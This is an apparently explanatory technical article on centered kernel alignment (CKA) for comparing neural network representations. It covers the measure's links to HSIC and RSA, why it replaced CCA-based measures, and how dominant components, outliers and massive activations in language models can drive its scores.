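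The RBF kernel can find such a relationship because it compares more than the raw values. Every kernel is a dot product between two lists of features computed from the inputs. For the linear kernel the list is just the activations, while for the RBF kernel it is an infinite list of nonlinear functions of them. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature in the first variable's list and every feature in the second's. These covariances form a cross-covariance matrix when the lists are finite and a cross-covariance operator when they are infinite. In the three-example case, the RBF kernel's list includes functions that, like the square, have the same value at −1 and 1. These functions covary with the second unit, and RBF CKA is 0.26 with the bandwidth set to the median distance.

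Independent variables always have a true HSIC of zero, since no function of one covaries with any function of the other. A true HSIC of zero guarantees independence only if the kernel's features are rich enough to pick up every possible relationship. Such kernels, including the RBF kernel, are called universal. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005), in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, proved that universal kernels give the same guarantee for two related measures. The linear kernel is not universal, so a linear CKA of zero rules out only linear relationships between two layers. Kornblith and colleagues add that even with a universal kernel, HSIC doesn't estimate mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

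Gretton and colleagues recommended HSIC partly because it was easier to compute than earlier kernel tests of dependence and had no regularization setting to choose. They also tried it on independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, and found it competitive with existing methods.

Two other well-known statistics are HSIC in a different form. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing the averages of their kernel features. HSIC is the squared discrepancy between the distribution of the real pairs of values and that of randomly matched pairs. If the variables were independent, these two distributions would be the same.

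The other statistic, distance covariance, starts from distances instead of kernels. It centers the rows and columns of two tables of distances, multiplies matching entries and averages the products. Josse and Holmes show that RV can be written in the same form as the normalized version, distance correlation, except with squared distances. Squaring makes many terms cancel, which is why RV detects only linear relationships. Distance covariance is zero only when the variables are independent, provided that they have finite means. It equals four times HSIC when the kernels generate the distances, a result that Sejdinovic and colleagues established in 2013 and *Interpretation and visualization of distance covariance through additive decomposition of correlations formula* (2023) restates.

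The normalization that turns HSIC into CKA also has a precedent in statistics. Josse and Holmes credit Purdom with an "RV for kernels", which is HSIC normalized in the same way.

### Agreement with representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists compare tables of distances using a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Williams showed that RSA gives the same scores as CKA once it includes a centering step. RSA has a large separate literature, and many researchers regard the two as different methods.

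The argument takes a few lines. The squared distance between examples i and j can be written in terms of the Gram matrix:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Centering the rows and columns of D removes the first two terms, just as it did in the large-bandwidth limit of the RBF kernel. What remains is the centered Gram matrix multiplied by −2. The same factor appears in the other network's table, so the cosine between the two tables doesn't change. (The two factors of −2 also explain the four in the link between HSIC and distance covariance.)

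Linear CKA is therefore the same as RSA with squared Euclidean distances, provided that the researcher centers both tables and compares them by their cosine. RBF CKA is the same as centered RSA with a dissimilarity of 2 − 2k, where k is the kernel value. This dissimilarity is the levelling-off distance described in the last section, and topological RSA, a recent variant, uses a similar one. The equivalence also holds for correlation distance, which is common in neuroscience and equals one minus the correlation between two response patterns. The matching kernel is then the correlation itself.

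The mathematics was not entirely new. Williams notes that Sejdinovic and colleagues had published essentially the same result, and Josse and Holmes had written RV as a cosine between centered tables of squared distances. Neuroscientists and deep learning researchers had largely overlooked the connection.

Published RSA and CKA scores still differ because RSA studies usually leave out the centering. Many also replace the cosine with a correlation. A Pearson correlation between the entries of two distance tables is known in ecology as the Mantel coefficient, and it subtracts only the overall mean, the kind of centering that Cortes and colleagues rejected. Other studies use Spearman's correlation, which keeps only the rank order of the distances, and Williams's proof doesn't cover it. The three-example case shows how far apart the results can be:

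| Measure | What each table holds | Centering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, RV or centered RSA | Squared distances or dot products | Rows and columns | 0 |
| RSA with cosine | Squared distances | None | 0.33 |
| RSA with Pearson correlation | Squared distances | Overall mean only | −1 |
| Squared distance correlation | Distances | Rows and columns | 0.32 |
| RBF CKA | RBF kernel values | Rows and columns | 0.26 |

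The −1 arises because the two examples that are furthest apart in the first layer coincide in the second. The contrast is extreme with only three pairs of examples, but the scores would differ in a larger data set too. The 0.33 is an artefact of not centering. Distances are never negative, so two uncentered tables always score as somewhat similar, and Williams points out that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring this score below 1/3. Centering restores a true zero. Williams doesn't recommend it for all RSA studies, but leaves the question to further research. An RSA score from one paper and a CKA score from another are comparable only if the dissimilarity, the centering and the final comparison all match.

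Because of this equivalence, the error bound that Cortes and colleagues proved for a limited number of examples applies directly to centered RSA, and statistical methods that neuroscientists developed for RSA can be adapted for CKA.

### What the 2019 paper added

Kornblith and colleagues cited RV, Tucker's coefficient, HSIC and both versions of kernel alignment, and didn't present the formula as new. Their contribution was to apply it to the hidden layers of trained networks and to argue that it suits this use better than the alternatives.

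Statisticians had left that choice to the user. Josse and Holmes write that a coefficient based on canonical correlations may work better when the variables that two tables share have small variances, and that RV is preferable when the original scale matters, as when comparing the shapes of organisms. Their advice doesn't settle which case applies to neural networks.

Kornblith and colleagues considered how networks learn to decide which properties a similarity index should have. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If the starting weights favour no direction, rotating a layer's activations does not change the range of courses that training can take, but stretching them does. In the simplest networks, for example, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. A similarity index for trained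 networks should therefore stay the same under rotation but depend on the relative amounts of variation in different directions, as linear CKA does.

They also cared about scale because distances between activations are useful in practice. For example, programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting use these distances to measure how alike two images look. An index that is unaffected by stretching loses this information.

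The argument supports a family of measures more than one formula, because several weightings of the principal components, including CKA's, would make a measure insensitive to rotation but sensitive to stretching. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether a different weighting, or a kernel other than linear or RBF, would suit neural networks better.

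## Why did CKA become the default after 2019?

Before 2019, researchers mostly compared trained networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or a variant of it. Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against those measures and ran a test that CKA passed and the others failed. The arguments have held up better than the test. CKA also spread for practical reasons.

### The measures already in use

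CCA finds a weighted sum of X's features and a weighted sum of Y's features whose values across the examples are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower layer has features. The score is the mean of the pairs' correlations or the mean of the squared correlations.

CCA gives every direction equal weight, however little variance it carries, so noise can have a large influence. To address this, Raghu and colleagues proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) in 2017. It runs CCA on only the top principal components of each layer, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. In 2018, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's original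 activations.

Kornblith and colleagues included linear regression in the comparison, although they knew of no earlier use of it to measure similarity between neural networks. It predicts each feature of one layer from all the features of the other, and the score is the share of variance that the predictions explain. They showed that squaring PWCCA's correlations and the dot products used to compute its weights turns it into linear regression.

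The three small representations from the section on the formula show how these measures differ. The strong pattern in X is also strong in Y but weak in Z.

| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of the variance | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PWCCA, weighted by X | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PWCCA, weighted by the other layer | 0.75 | 0.25 |
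| Regression, predicting X | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Regression, predicting the other layer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.11 |

CCA does not distinguish between layers that share high-variance components and layers that share only low-variance ones. PWCCA and regression take account of variance in only one of the two layers, so the result depends on which layer comes first. SVCCA's result depends on the variance cut-off, because each component counts either fully or not at all. CKA weights the components of both layers by their variance and needs no cut-off.

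### Why full linear invariance fails in wide layers

Replacing X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, doesn't change the CCA score. Such a matrix can rotate, stretch or skew the cloud of points, but not flatten it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any index with this invariance can't distinguish between representations when the layers are wide enough.

Suppose that X and Y both have n rows and p columns, and that both have rank n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many features as examples. The theorem states that an index s with this invariance then gives X and Y the same score against every third representation Z. The proof takes four steps:

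1. Add p − n rows to X that span all the directions at right angles to its existing rows. The result, X′, is a square invertible matrix. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y.
4. The index ignores A, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The index would score X and Y alike even if X were a trained layer and Y were random noise. Centering removes one dimension, so centered data has this problem at rank n − 1, where n is the number of examples. With four examples, for instance, any two layers that each have three linearly independent centered features get a perfect CCA score.

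Some real layers reach this limit. The convolutional layer in the earlier cost example has 65,536 features, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues found it unnatural that a similarity index might need more examples than the network was trained on. The scores also become misleading well before the limit. For unrelated random data, the mean squared CCA correlation averages about p/n, where p is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of examples. With 20,000 features and 50,000 examples, that is about 0.4.

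The theorem doesn't apply to CKA, which is unchanged only by rotation, reflection and overall scaling. The matrix A that turns X into Y usually has to stretch or skew the points, and this affects the CKA score. CKA therefore stays informative in layers with more neurons than the data set has examples, although small samples inflate its score too.

### The case for ignoring stretching

Raghu and colleagues had a good reason to want full linear invariance. A fully connected layer that receives X computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β holds a constant for each unit and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If XA replaces X, where A is an invertible matrix, then replacing W with A⁻¹W keeps the output the same. Because the next layer can undo any invertible linear change in this way, the change seems to make no difference to what the network does. On this view, Y and Z in the table's example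 are the same representation, and their CKA of 0.22 is far too low.

Kornblith and colleagues agreed that this was intuitive but argued that training is sensitive to such changes even if the finished network isn't. Their main reason, covered in the last section, was that gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. They added that the scale of the inputs affects which solution a network reaches if it has more weights than it needs or if training stops early. They also saw the popularity of batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations during training, as a sign that scale matters in practice.

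Their other reason was that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, as described earlier. The networks therefore share scale, and an index that ignores it can't distinguish two networks that match only in their largest components from two that match only in their smallest.

An index that is unaffected by both rotation and the scaling of individual features still has the theorem's problem. Any invertible linear map can be broken into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations), so such an index is also unaffected by every invertible linear map.

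CKA is in effect CCA weighted by eigenvalues, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also notes. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the two are continuously linked by a version of CCA that penalizes large weights. With no penalty it gives CCA, and as the penalty grows, the suitably normalized score approaches CKA. They did not use the intermediate versions because they require choosing a penalty, and choosing it by testing on held-out data would be slow and would make the score depend on sample size.

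A similarity measure can be invariant to too many transformations. Mutual information, for example, is unchanged by any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers is therefore the same, no matter how much the arrangement of the examples changes between them.

The reply to Raghu and colleagues works best for questions about training, such as whether two runs learned the same thing. It is weaker for questions about what information a later layer could extract, because that layer can compensate for stretching. Klabunde and colleagues describe both positions and treat the choice as dependent on the case, as in their example of word representations.

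### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues also wanted a practical test of similarity indexes. They reasoned that if two networks differ only in their random seeds, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer. An index that fails to find this match is probably missing something important.

Kornblith et al. (2019) trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. Each had nine layers plus an output layer, which they left out of the test. For every layer of every network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other nine networks and recorded how often it was the one at the same depth. Regression and PWCCA scores depend on the order in which two layers are compared, so they added the scores for both orders.

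| Index | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% |

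Random guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time, so the CCA measures did only slightly better than chance, or worse. Changing the SVCCA cut-off didn't help. The low scores also weren't due to a small sample, since Kornblith and colleagues used the training images, which gave the CCA methods more examples than the test set would have.

Layer width probably explains much of the failure. The first two layers of these networks have 16,384 features each when flattened, while the last layer tested has 64. Chance correlations increase with width, so under CCA a narrow layer can score as more similar to a wide early layer than to its counterpart in another network. This would also explain why the mean correlation scored well below chance.

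Without CKA's normalizing denominator, linear HSIC favors layers with large activations. Adding the denominator raised the accuracy from 22.2% to 99.3%.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of different designs, where no one knows in advance which layers should match. Only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence between the layers of the small network and those of a 14-layer ResNet.

### The test on transformers

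CKA had no such lead on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the ten translation networks described earlier, comparing 12 steps in each network's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They used the activations for 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded them at four points within each step. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for five of the indexes:

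| Index | After normalization | After feature scaling | After attention or feed-forward operation | End of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

Every index did far better than the 8% expected from guessing. CCA and PWCCA both beat linear CKA at three of the four points. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 was the best index at three points, but with a bandwidth of 0.2 it scored below CCA at all four.

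The layers of these transformers all have the same width, so no layer gains an advantage from having more features. The contrast with the convolutional networks suggests that CCA fails mainly when layers are very wide or differ in width.

A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), fits this explanation. It tested whether each measure gives lower similarity to layers of a network that are further apart, using a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. PWCCA scored 1.00 on BERT, a language model whose layers all have the same width, but only 0.11 on a ResNet, whose layers vary in width. CKA scored 0.96 on BERT and 0.87 on the ResNet.

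### What a correct match proves

The layer-matching test assumes that corresponding layers are the most similar. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues point out that tests of this kind are only as valid as their assumed groupings, which need a clear justification. The assumption is reasonable for a small network that changes its representation at every layer. In a very deep network, several consecutive layers may be almost identical, so matching a layer to the neighbour of the "correct" one may not be a meaningful mistake. Networks trained from different seeds could also do the same processing at slightly different depths.

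The argument for CKA is also somewhat circular. Earlier studies had found little similarity between the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds, and Kornblith and colleagues chose their index partly because it agreed with the intuition that such networks should be similar. The circularity is limited because the test uses only the order of the scores, so an index could match every layer correctly while giving every pair a low score. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a CKA of 0.9, for example, means two layers are nearly the same.

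Other researchers have since run layer-matching tests with different networks and measures. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed four such studies, including the original, and found that no measure was consistently best. The near-perfect score on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that CKA works better than the CCA measures on small convolutional networks, but it doesn't establish a general ranking.

### How CKA became the usual choice

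The switch to CKA wasn't immediate. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, July 2019) still used SVCCA as its main measure because SVCCA's use had grown in both neuroscience and machine learning. CKA appeared only as a check in an appendix, where it gave similar results on whether networks clustered according to their design. The 2,880 networks trained on each of three tasks had at most 256 units, so they avoided the extreme widths at which CCA works worst.

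Two of the best-known later studies used CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith studied wide and deep ResNets, and Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared ResNets with vision transformers. Kornblith and Maithra Raghu, the first author of the SVCCA paper, worked on both. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) cites both studies when it calls linear CKA a popular, leading choice.

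CKA was also easy to adopt. Linear CKA needs three matrix products and a division, which takes only a few lines of code. CCA has to break each matrix down into independent directions, and the result can be unstable when some of them carry very little variance. SVCCA reduces the instability but requires the researcher to choose a cut-off. Linear CKA has no settings, gives the same score whichever layer comes first, and accepts layers of any width, so a researcher can run it unchanged on every pair of layers.

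CKA's results were also easy to read, because readers could see the pattern in a heat map without knowing what any particular score meant. For the ten small CIFAR-10 networks, the CKA heat map had a clear diagonal where corresponding layers were compared, while the maps from CCA, SVCCA and regression didn't show the layer structure.

Some later papers repeat the case against CCA inaccurately. *MIPIC* (2026), which proposes a training method, prefers CKA partly because CCA takes a lot of computation for very wide layers, which is a fair reason. But it also wrongly describes CCA as sensitive to simple transformations of the features. CCA does not change under any invertible linear transformation, and Kornblith and colleagues objected to that invariance. The sensitivity they described was to small disturbances in the data when some directions have very little variance.

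Surveys from 2023 to 2025 show how common CKA had become. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review of work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, uses the 2019 CKA paper as its example of how machine learning researchers measure similarity. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls CKA "one of the most widely used metrics" for comparing neural representations. It adds that researchers often prefer CKA for its robustness and interpretability, while CCA remains useful for closely related representations. These are experts' impressions rather than counts of published papers, but they agree.

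By 2026, papers could use CKA without much justification. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) lists CCA, SVCCA and RSA as alternatives but uses linear CKA, averaged over layers, by default. It checks its findings with three other versions of CKA and a second way of combining the layers, and the trends are consistent.

Such checks matter because popularity is a poor guide to which measure suits a task. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues found that researchers often choose a similarity measure without much justification. Across their six tests, CKA ranked first of 24 measures for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. They recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models and, overall, Jaccard similarity for vision models. Jaccard similarity measures how much each example's nearest neighbours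 overlap between the two representations.

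## Which parts of a representation decide the score?

CKA weights each match between two principal components by the product of their variances, so a few components with high variance can determine the score regardless of the rest of the layer.

### One shared feature among a thousand

Suppose two layers have 1,001 units each. One unit has a variance of 1,000 and responds identically in both layers. The other 1,000 units in each layer have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with one another and with everything in the other layer. With enough examples to make chance correlations negligible, only one pair of components matches, and it contributes 1,000 × 1,000 = 10⁶ to the numerator. (The formula uses eigenvalues, which are the variances times n − 1, but that factor cancels.) Each layer's squared variances sum to 10⁶ + 1,000 = 1,001,000, so CKA is 10⁶/1,001,000 ≈ 0.999.

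The shared unit holds half of each layer's variance, so 0.5 might seem a fairer score. Making the unit weaker lowers CKA slowly at first:

| Variance of the shared unit | Share of the layer's variance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.91 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.09 |

A shared feature with 3% of the variance can therefore produce a CKA of 0.5 if the remaining variance is spread thinly. Conversely, if the layers shared all 1,000 small features but each had its own large one, their CKA would be 0.001.

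The **participation ratio**, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ are the component variances, estimates how many components carry a layer's variance. It equals the number of components when all have the same variance and approaches 1 when one dominates. A low ratio is a useful warning sign that a few components may decide the score. With a shared unit of variance 1,000, each layer in the example has 1,001 components but a participation ratio of about 4.

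Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the weighting in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by adjusting random noise step by step to increase its similarity score with a reference data set, such as recordings from monkeys' brains. In a test case with two components, the noise soon matched the larger one, but it matched the smaller one only when CKA was already very high. For one set of recordings, even noise with a CKA close to 1 was a worse guide than the real recordings to whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion.

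The smaller component appeared much earlier when Cloos and colleagues optimized the angular Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining angle. The cosine of that angle depends on the variances rather than their squares. For the two layers above, it equals the shared unit's share of the variance, so it would be 0.5, compared with a CKA of 0.999.

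### Which components trained networks share

Kornblith and colleagues (2019) also examined which components two networks trained from different random seeds share. Multiplying one network's Gram matrix K by one of its eigenvectors changes the eigenvector's length but not its direction. They multiplied the other network's Gram matrix L by the same eigenvector and measured how much its length and direction changed. If L has nearly the same effect as K, both networks spread the examples out in the same way along that component.

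For two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, K and L had similar effects only on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the last pooling layer, which has 64 units, the two networks shared about ten dimensions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the shared dimensions may do little more than separate the classes. The other fifty or so dimensions could differ completely with little effect on CKA.

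Large components also seem to drive CKA in language models. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) computed the average CKA between each layer and its neighbours in two Llama-2 chat models. They then used CCA to measure how similar the top few components of neighbouring layers were. In the smaller model, on one set of instructions, the first component barely changed from layer to layer. The similarity of the top three components fell sharply at layers 4 and 12, as CKA did, but the similarity of the top ten did not follow CKA.

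Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on five data sets. For the larger model, the rank correlation between CKA and agreement on the top three components was between 0.88 and 0.94. For the smaller model, it was between 0.86 and 0.95 on four data sets but only 0.41 on the fifth, where agreement on the top four components correlated better with CKA. The changes in CKA from layer to layer thus mostly reflected two or three directions out of thousands.

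### What happens when some of the points move

Moving a group of examples away from the rest creates a new large component. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to linear CKA. Take a centered representation X and a subset S that contains a fraction ρ of its examples. Leave S in place and move every other example a distance c in one direction, which gives a second representation, Y. As c grows, CKA(X, Y) tends to:

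ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / mean‖x‖² · √(participation ratio of X)

Here mean‖x‖² is the average squared length of the rows of X. The result follows in four steps:

1. After centering, the shift puts the examples in S at −(1 − ρ)c along the chosen direction and the others at ρc. For large c, these positions outweigh everything else in Y. Its Gram matrix is then approximately c²ttᵀ, where t is a list with −(1 − ρ) for each example in S and ρ for each of the others.
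2. With this Gram matrix, CKA becomes tᵀKt / (‖K‖ · ‖t‖²). The distance c has cancelled, and ‖t‖² = nρ(1 − ρ).
3. The numerator tᵀKt equals ‖Xᵀt‖². Because the rows of X add up to zero, Xᵀt is minus the sum of the rows in S, so the numerator is n²ρ²‖mean of S‖².
4. By the definition of the participation ratio, ‖K‖ = n · mean‖x‖² / √(participation ratio). Substituting these values gives the limit.

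When some examples in Y move very far, CKA depends only on the component of Y that separates them from the rest. As the shift grows, CKA approaches a limit that measures how much of X's variation is between the same two groups.

The same formula covers a single outlier, because moving every point except one is the same, after centering, as moving that one point the other way. For 10,000 points with a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that starts at an ordinary distance from the center, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × 10 ≈ 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points keep exactly the same arrangement.

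A single point has to move a long way to have this effect. If 100 components share the variance equally, moving the point to 32 times the typical distance from the center lowers CKA to about 0.7, and moving it to 100 times that distance lowers CKA to about 0.1. A large group does not have to move nearly as far. Moving a random half of the points together by 0.6 times the typical distance lowers CKA to about 0.7.

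Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a similar cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same and the cubes never overlapped, but linear CKA between the original and the shifted data quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the distance grows.

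RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. It stayed high at 0.2 times the median, but probably only because RBF scores approach 1 at small bandwidths. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the points in the original data are about equally far apart, so 0.2 times the median is small enough to have this effect.

The second test used 10,000 training images and the last layer before the output of a small CIFAR-10 network. Davari and colleagues moved the representations of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to near zero, although one linear classifier could still label both the original and the shifted representations with over 90% accuracy. They also moved the representations of single images, plotting shifts of up to 5,000 units, and acknowledged that a low score required a relatively large shift.

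The limit can be higher. If every image sat at its class mean and the ten means were equally far apart, moving one class would give a limiting CKA of a third. Real images spread around their class means, which can lower the limit.

Such a shift need not affect the rest of the network. The next layer's output stays the same if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift. Training can also produce a shift like this. When Davari and colleagues trained a network to alter its own CKA heat map, the network moved part of one class away from the other images.

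### Outlier units and tokens in language models

Language models have two kinds of extreme values that could dominate CKA. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are huge values on very few tokens, from outlier features, which are units with large values on many tokens. Two Llama-2 models had 10 and 25 outlier features, and none of these units had massive activations.

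Massive activations can be thousands of times larger than ordinary values. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40. In layers with very large activations, one or two components accounted for 50–90% of the variance, while hundreds were needed in models without such activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that massive activations almost always occur at the first token of a text or at a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break.

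No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have measured directly how these values change CKA, but the effect can be estimated from the formula. Suppose that each row of a representation is a token from a 100-token text. Each layer has 100 ordinary units with a variance of 1, which are unrelated to those in the other layer. Each layer also has one unit with an activation of 100 on the first token of every text and 0 on all other tokens. The variance of this unit is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. The CKA between the layers is 99²/(99² + 100) ≈ 0.99, although the layers have only the unit that marks first tokens in common.

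If only one layer had the extra unit and the 100 ordinary units were identical in both, CKA would be about 0.10. Massive activations could therefore raise CKA between different layers or lower it between similar ones.

Comparisons between layers of one model are likely to show both effects. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's unusually long token vectors point almost the same way in every layer, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them. The layers after massive activations appear should therefore resemble one another under CKA and differ from the layers before. On a heat map, this would look like a bright square with a sharp edge, similar to the squares that a few dominant images can produce in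 ResNets.

The effect of massive activations on the score depends heavily on what each row represents. If each row is the last token of a text, the first token's massive activation isn't in the data. If each row is an average over a text's tokens, the massive activation adds nearly the same vector to every row, and centering removes most of it. Some of it remains when the texts differ in length, because the average divides it by the number of tokens, which leaves more of it in the rows for short texts.

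Outlier features seem to have a milder effect. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the unit with the most variance accounted for about 9% of the total on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. The top five together accounted for about 19%. Because CKA squares these shares, even 9% can have a large effect. A unit with that share would supply 81% of the sum of squares in CKA's denominator in a layer with a participation ratio of 100, and 16% in a layer with a ratio of 20.

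The most relevant large comparison of models does not settle which parts of a representation decide the CKA score. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) gave 21 language models the same sentences in ten languages and used CKA to compare each model's representations across languages. The models' average scores were all between 0.58 and 0.73. These averages had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with how well each model, once fine-tuned on English, did the same tasks in other languages. A measure based on nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.90.

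Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's narrow range to a model's activations tending to point in roughly the same direction. But centering removes a constant offset, which is the reason they give for another of their measures being unaffected. Large components that remain after centering are a more plausible cause, though the results don't clearly support that explanation either. Qwen3-8B and XGLM-4.5B had similar CKA scores (0.63 and 0.66), even though two components held 98% of the variance at the most relevant layer of Qwen3-8B and it took 1,702 to hold as much in XGLM-4.5B.

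### Whether large directions deserve the weight

An index that depends mostly on large components is suitable if those components are the ones that matter, and some evidence suggests that they often are. The largest components are the ones that networks trained from different seeds learn in common. Even outlier units can be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that those in the last layer of language models help to predict frequent words.

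For some purposes, the dominant directions are what a researcher wants to compare. *xKV* (2025) describes a way to save memory by compressing the stored results of several layers together. This works if the layers share dominant directions, and a high CKA is a good sign that they do.

The weighting may also change individual scores more than it changes the overall pattern. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared CKA with a version of RSA across many small regions of the brain. CKA gave higher scores to a region involved in recognizing objects and lower scores to early visual areas, whose responses vary along more dimensions. The two sets of scores still correlated at 0.91.

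But components with little variance can also hold important information. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a token from a model's activations. In the middle layers of several models, classifiers that used only the top components did no better than guessing, while those that used only the remaining directions, with about 2% of the variance, were 96–99% accurate. A change in how the model separates languages would barely affect CKA on the same activations.

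Davari and colleagues write that many applications of CKA may never involve the shifts they studied, and they advise using several measures together. They urge particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

### Ways to limit the influence of a few directions

The obvious remedies work on some kinds of domination but not others. The table shows the results of applying three of them to the examples above. The layers in those examples have almost nothing in common except one large unit or the extreme activations on first tokens, so a low score is better.

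| Method | One large shared unit | Extreme first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Standardizing each unit | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Removing the top component | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine kernel | 0.996 | 0.01 |

**Standardizing** divides each centered unit by its standard deviation, so every unit has the same variance. This makes the score depend on rotation. For example, if a rotation spread the large shared feature evenly over all 1,001 units, the units would already have equal variances, and standardizing would leave the score at 0.999. Standardizing also amplifies units that hardly respond to anything and discards the feature scales that helped linear CKA match the layers of translation networks.

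**Removing the top components** works however the representation is rotated, but it requires choosing how many to remove. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which studies outlier units in language models, mentions a rule of thumb of removing one component for every 100 units in the layer. For a layer of 1,000 units, that is ten components, which in an image classifier could account for most of what networks trained from two different seeds have in common.

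*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version to compare GPT-2's activations on clean and corrupted text. It finds the five units with the most variance in the clean activations and removes them from both representations. This treats both representations equally but, like standardizing, depends on the choice of axes. A gentler option is to clip the extreme values of those units, as *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* does at three standard deviations for a different statistic.

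**A cosine kernel** scales every example to the same length before comparing directions. An example with very large activations then counts no more than any other, which solves the problem of extreme first tokens. The method discards any information in the lengths, and it does little about a unit with large activations on most examples. *All Bark and No Bite* found that a few such units can dominate cosine similarity.

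**An RBF kernel** also limits the effect of a lone outlier, because a very distant point has almost zero similarity to every other point. It doesn't stop large groups of points that move together from changing the score, as the test with two cubes showed. A bandwidth small enough to resist such shifts makes CKA worse at matching layers. In the original CIFAR-10 test, RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance was clearly worse at this than linear CKA.

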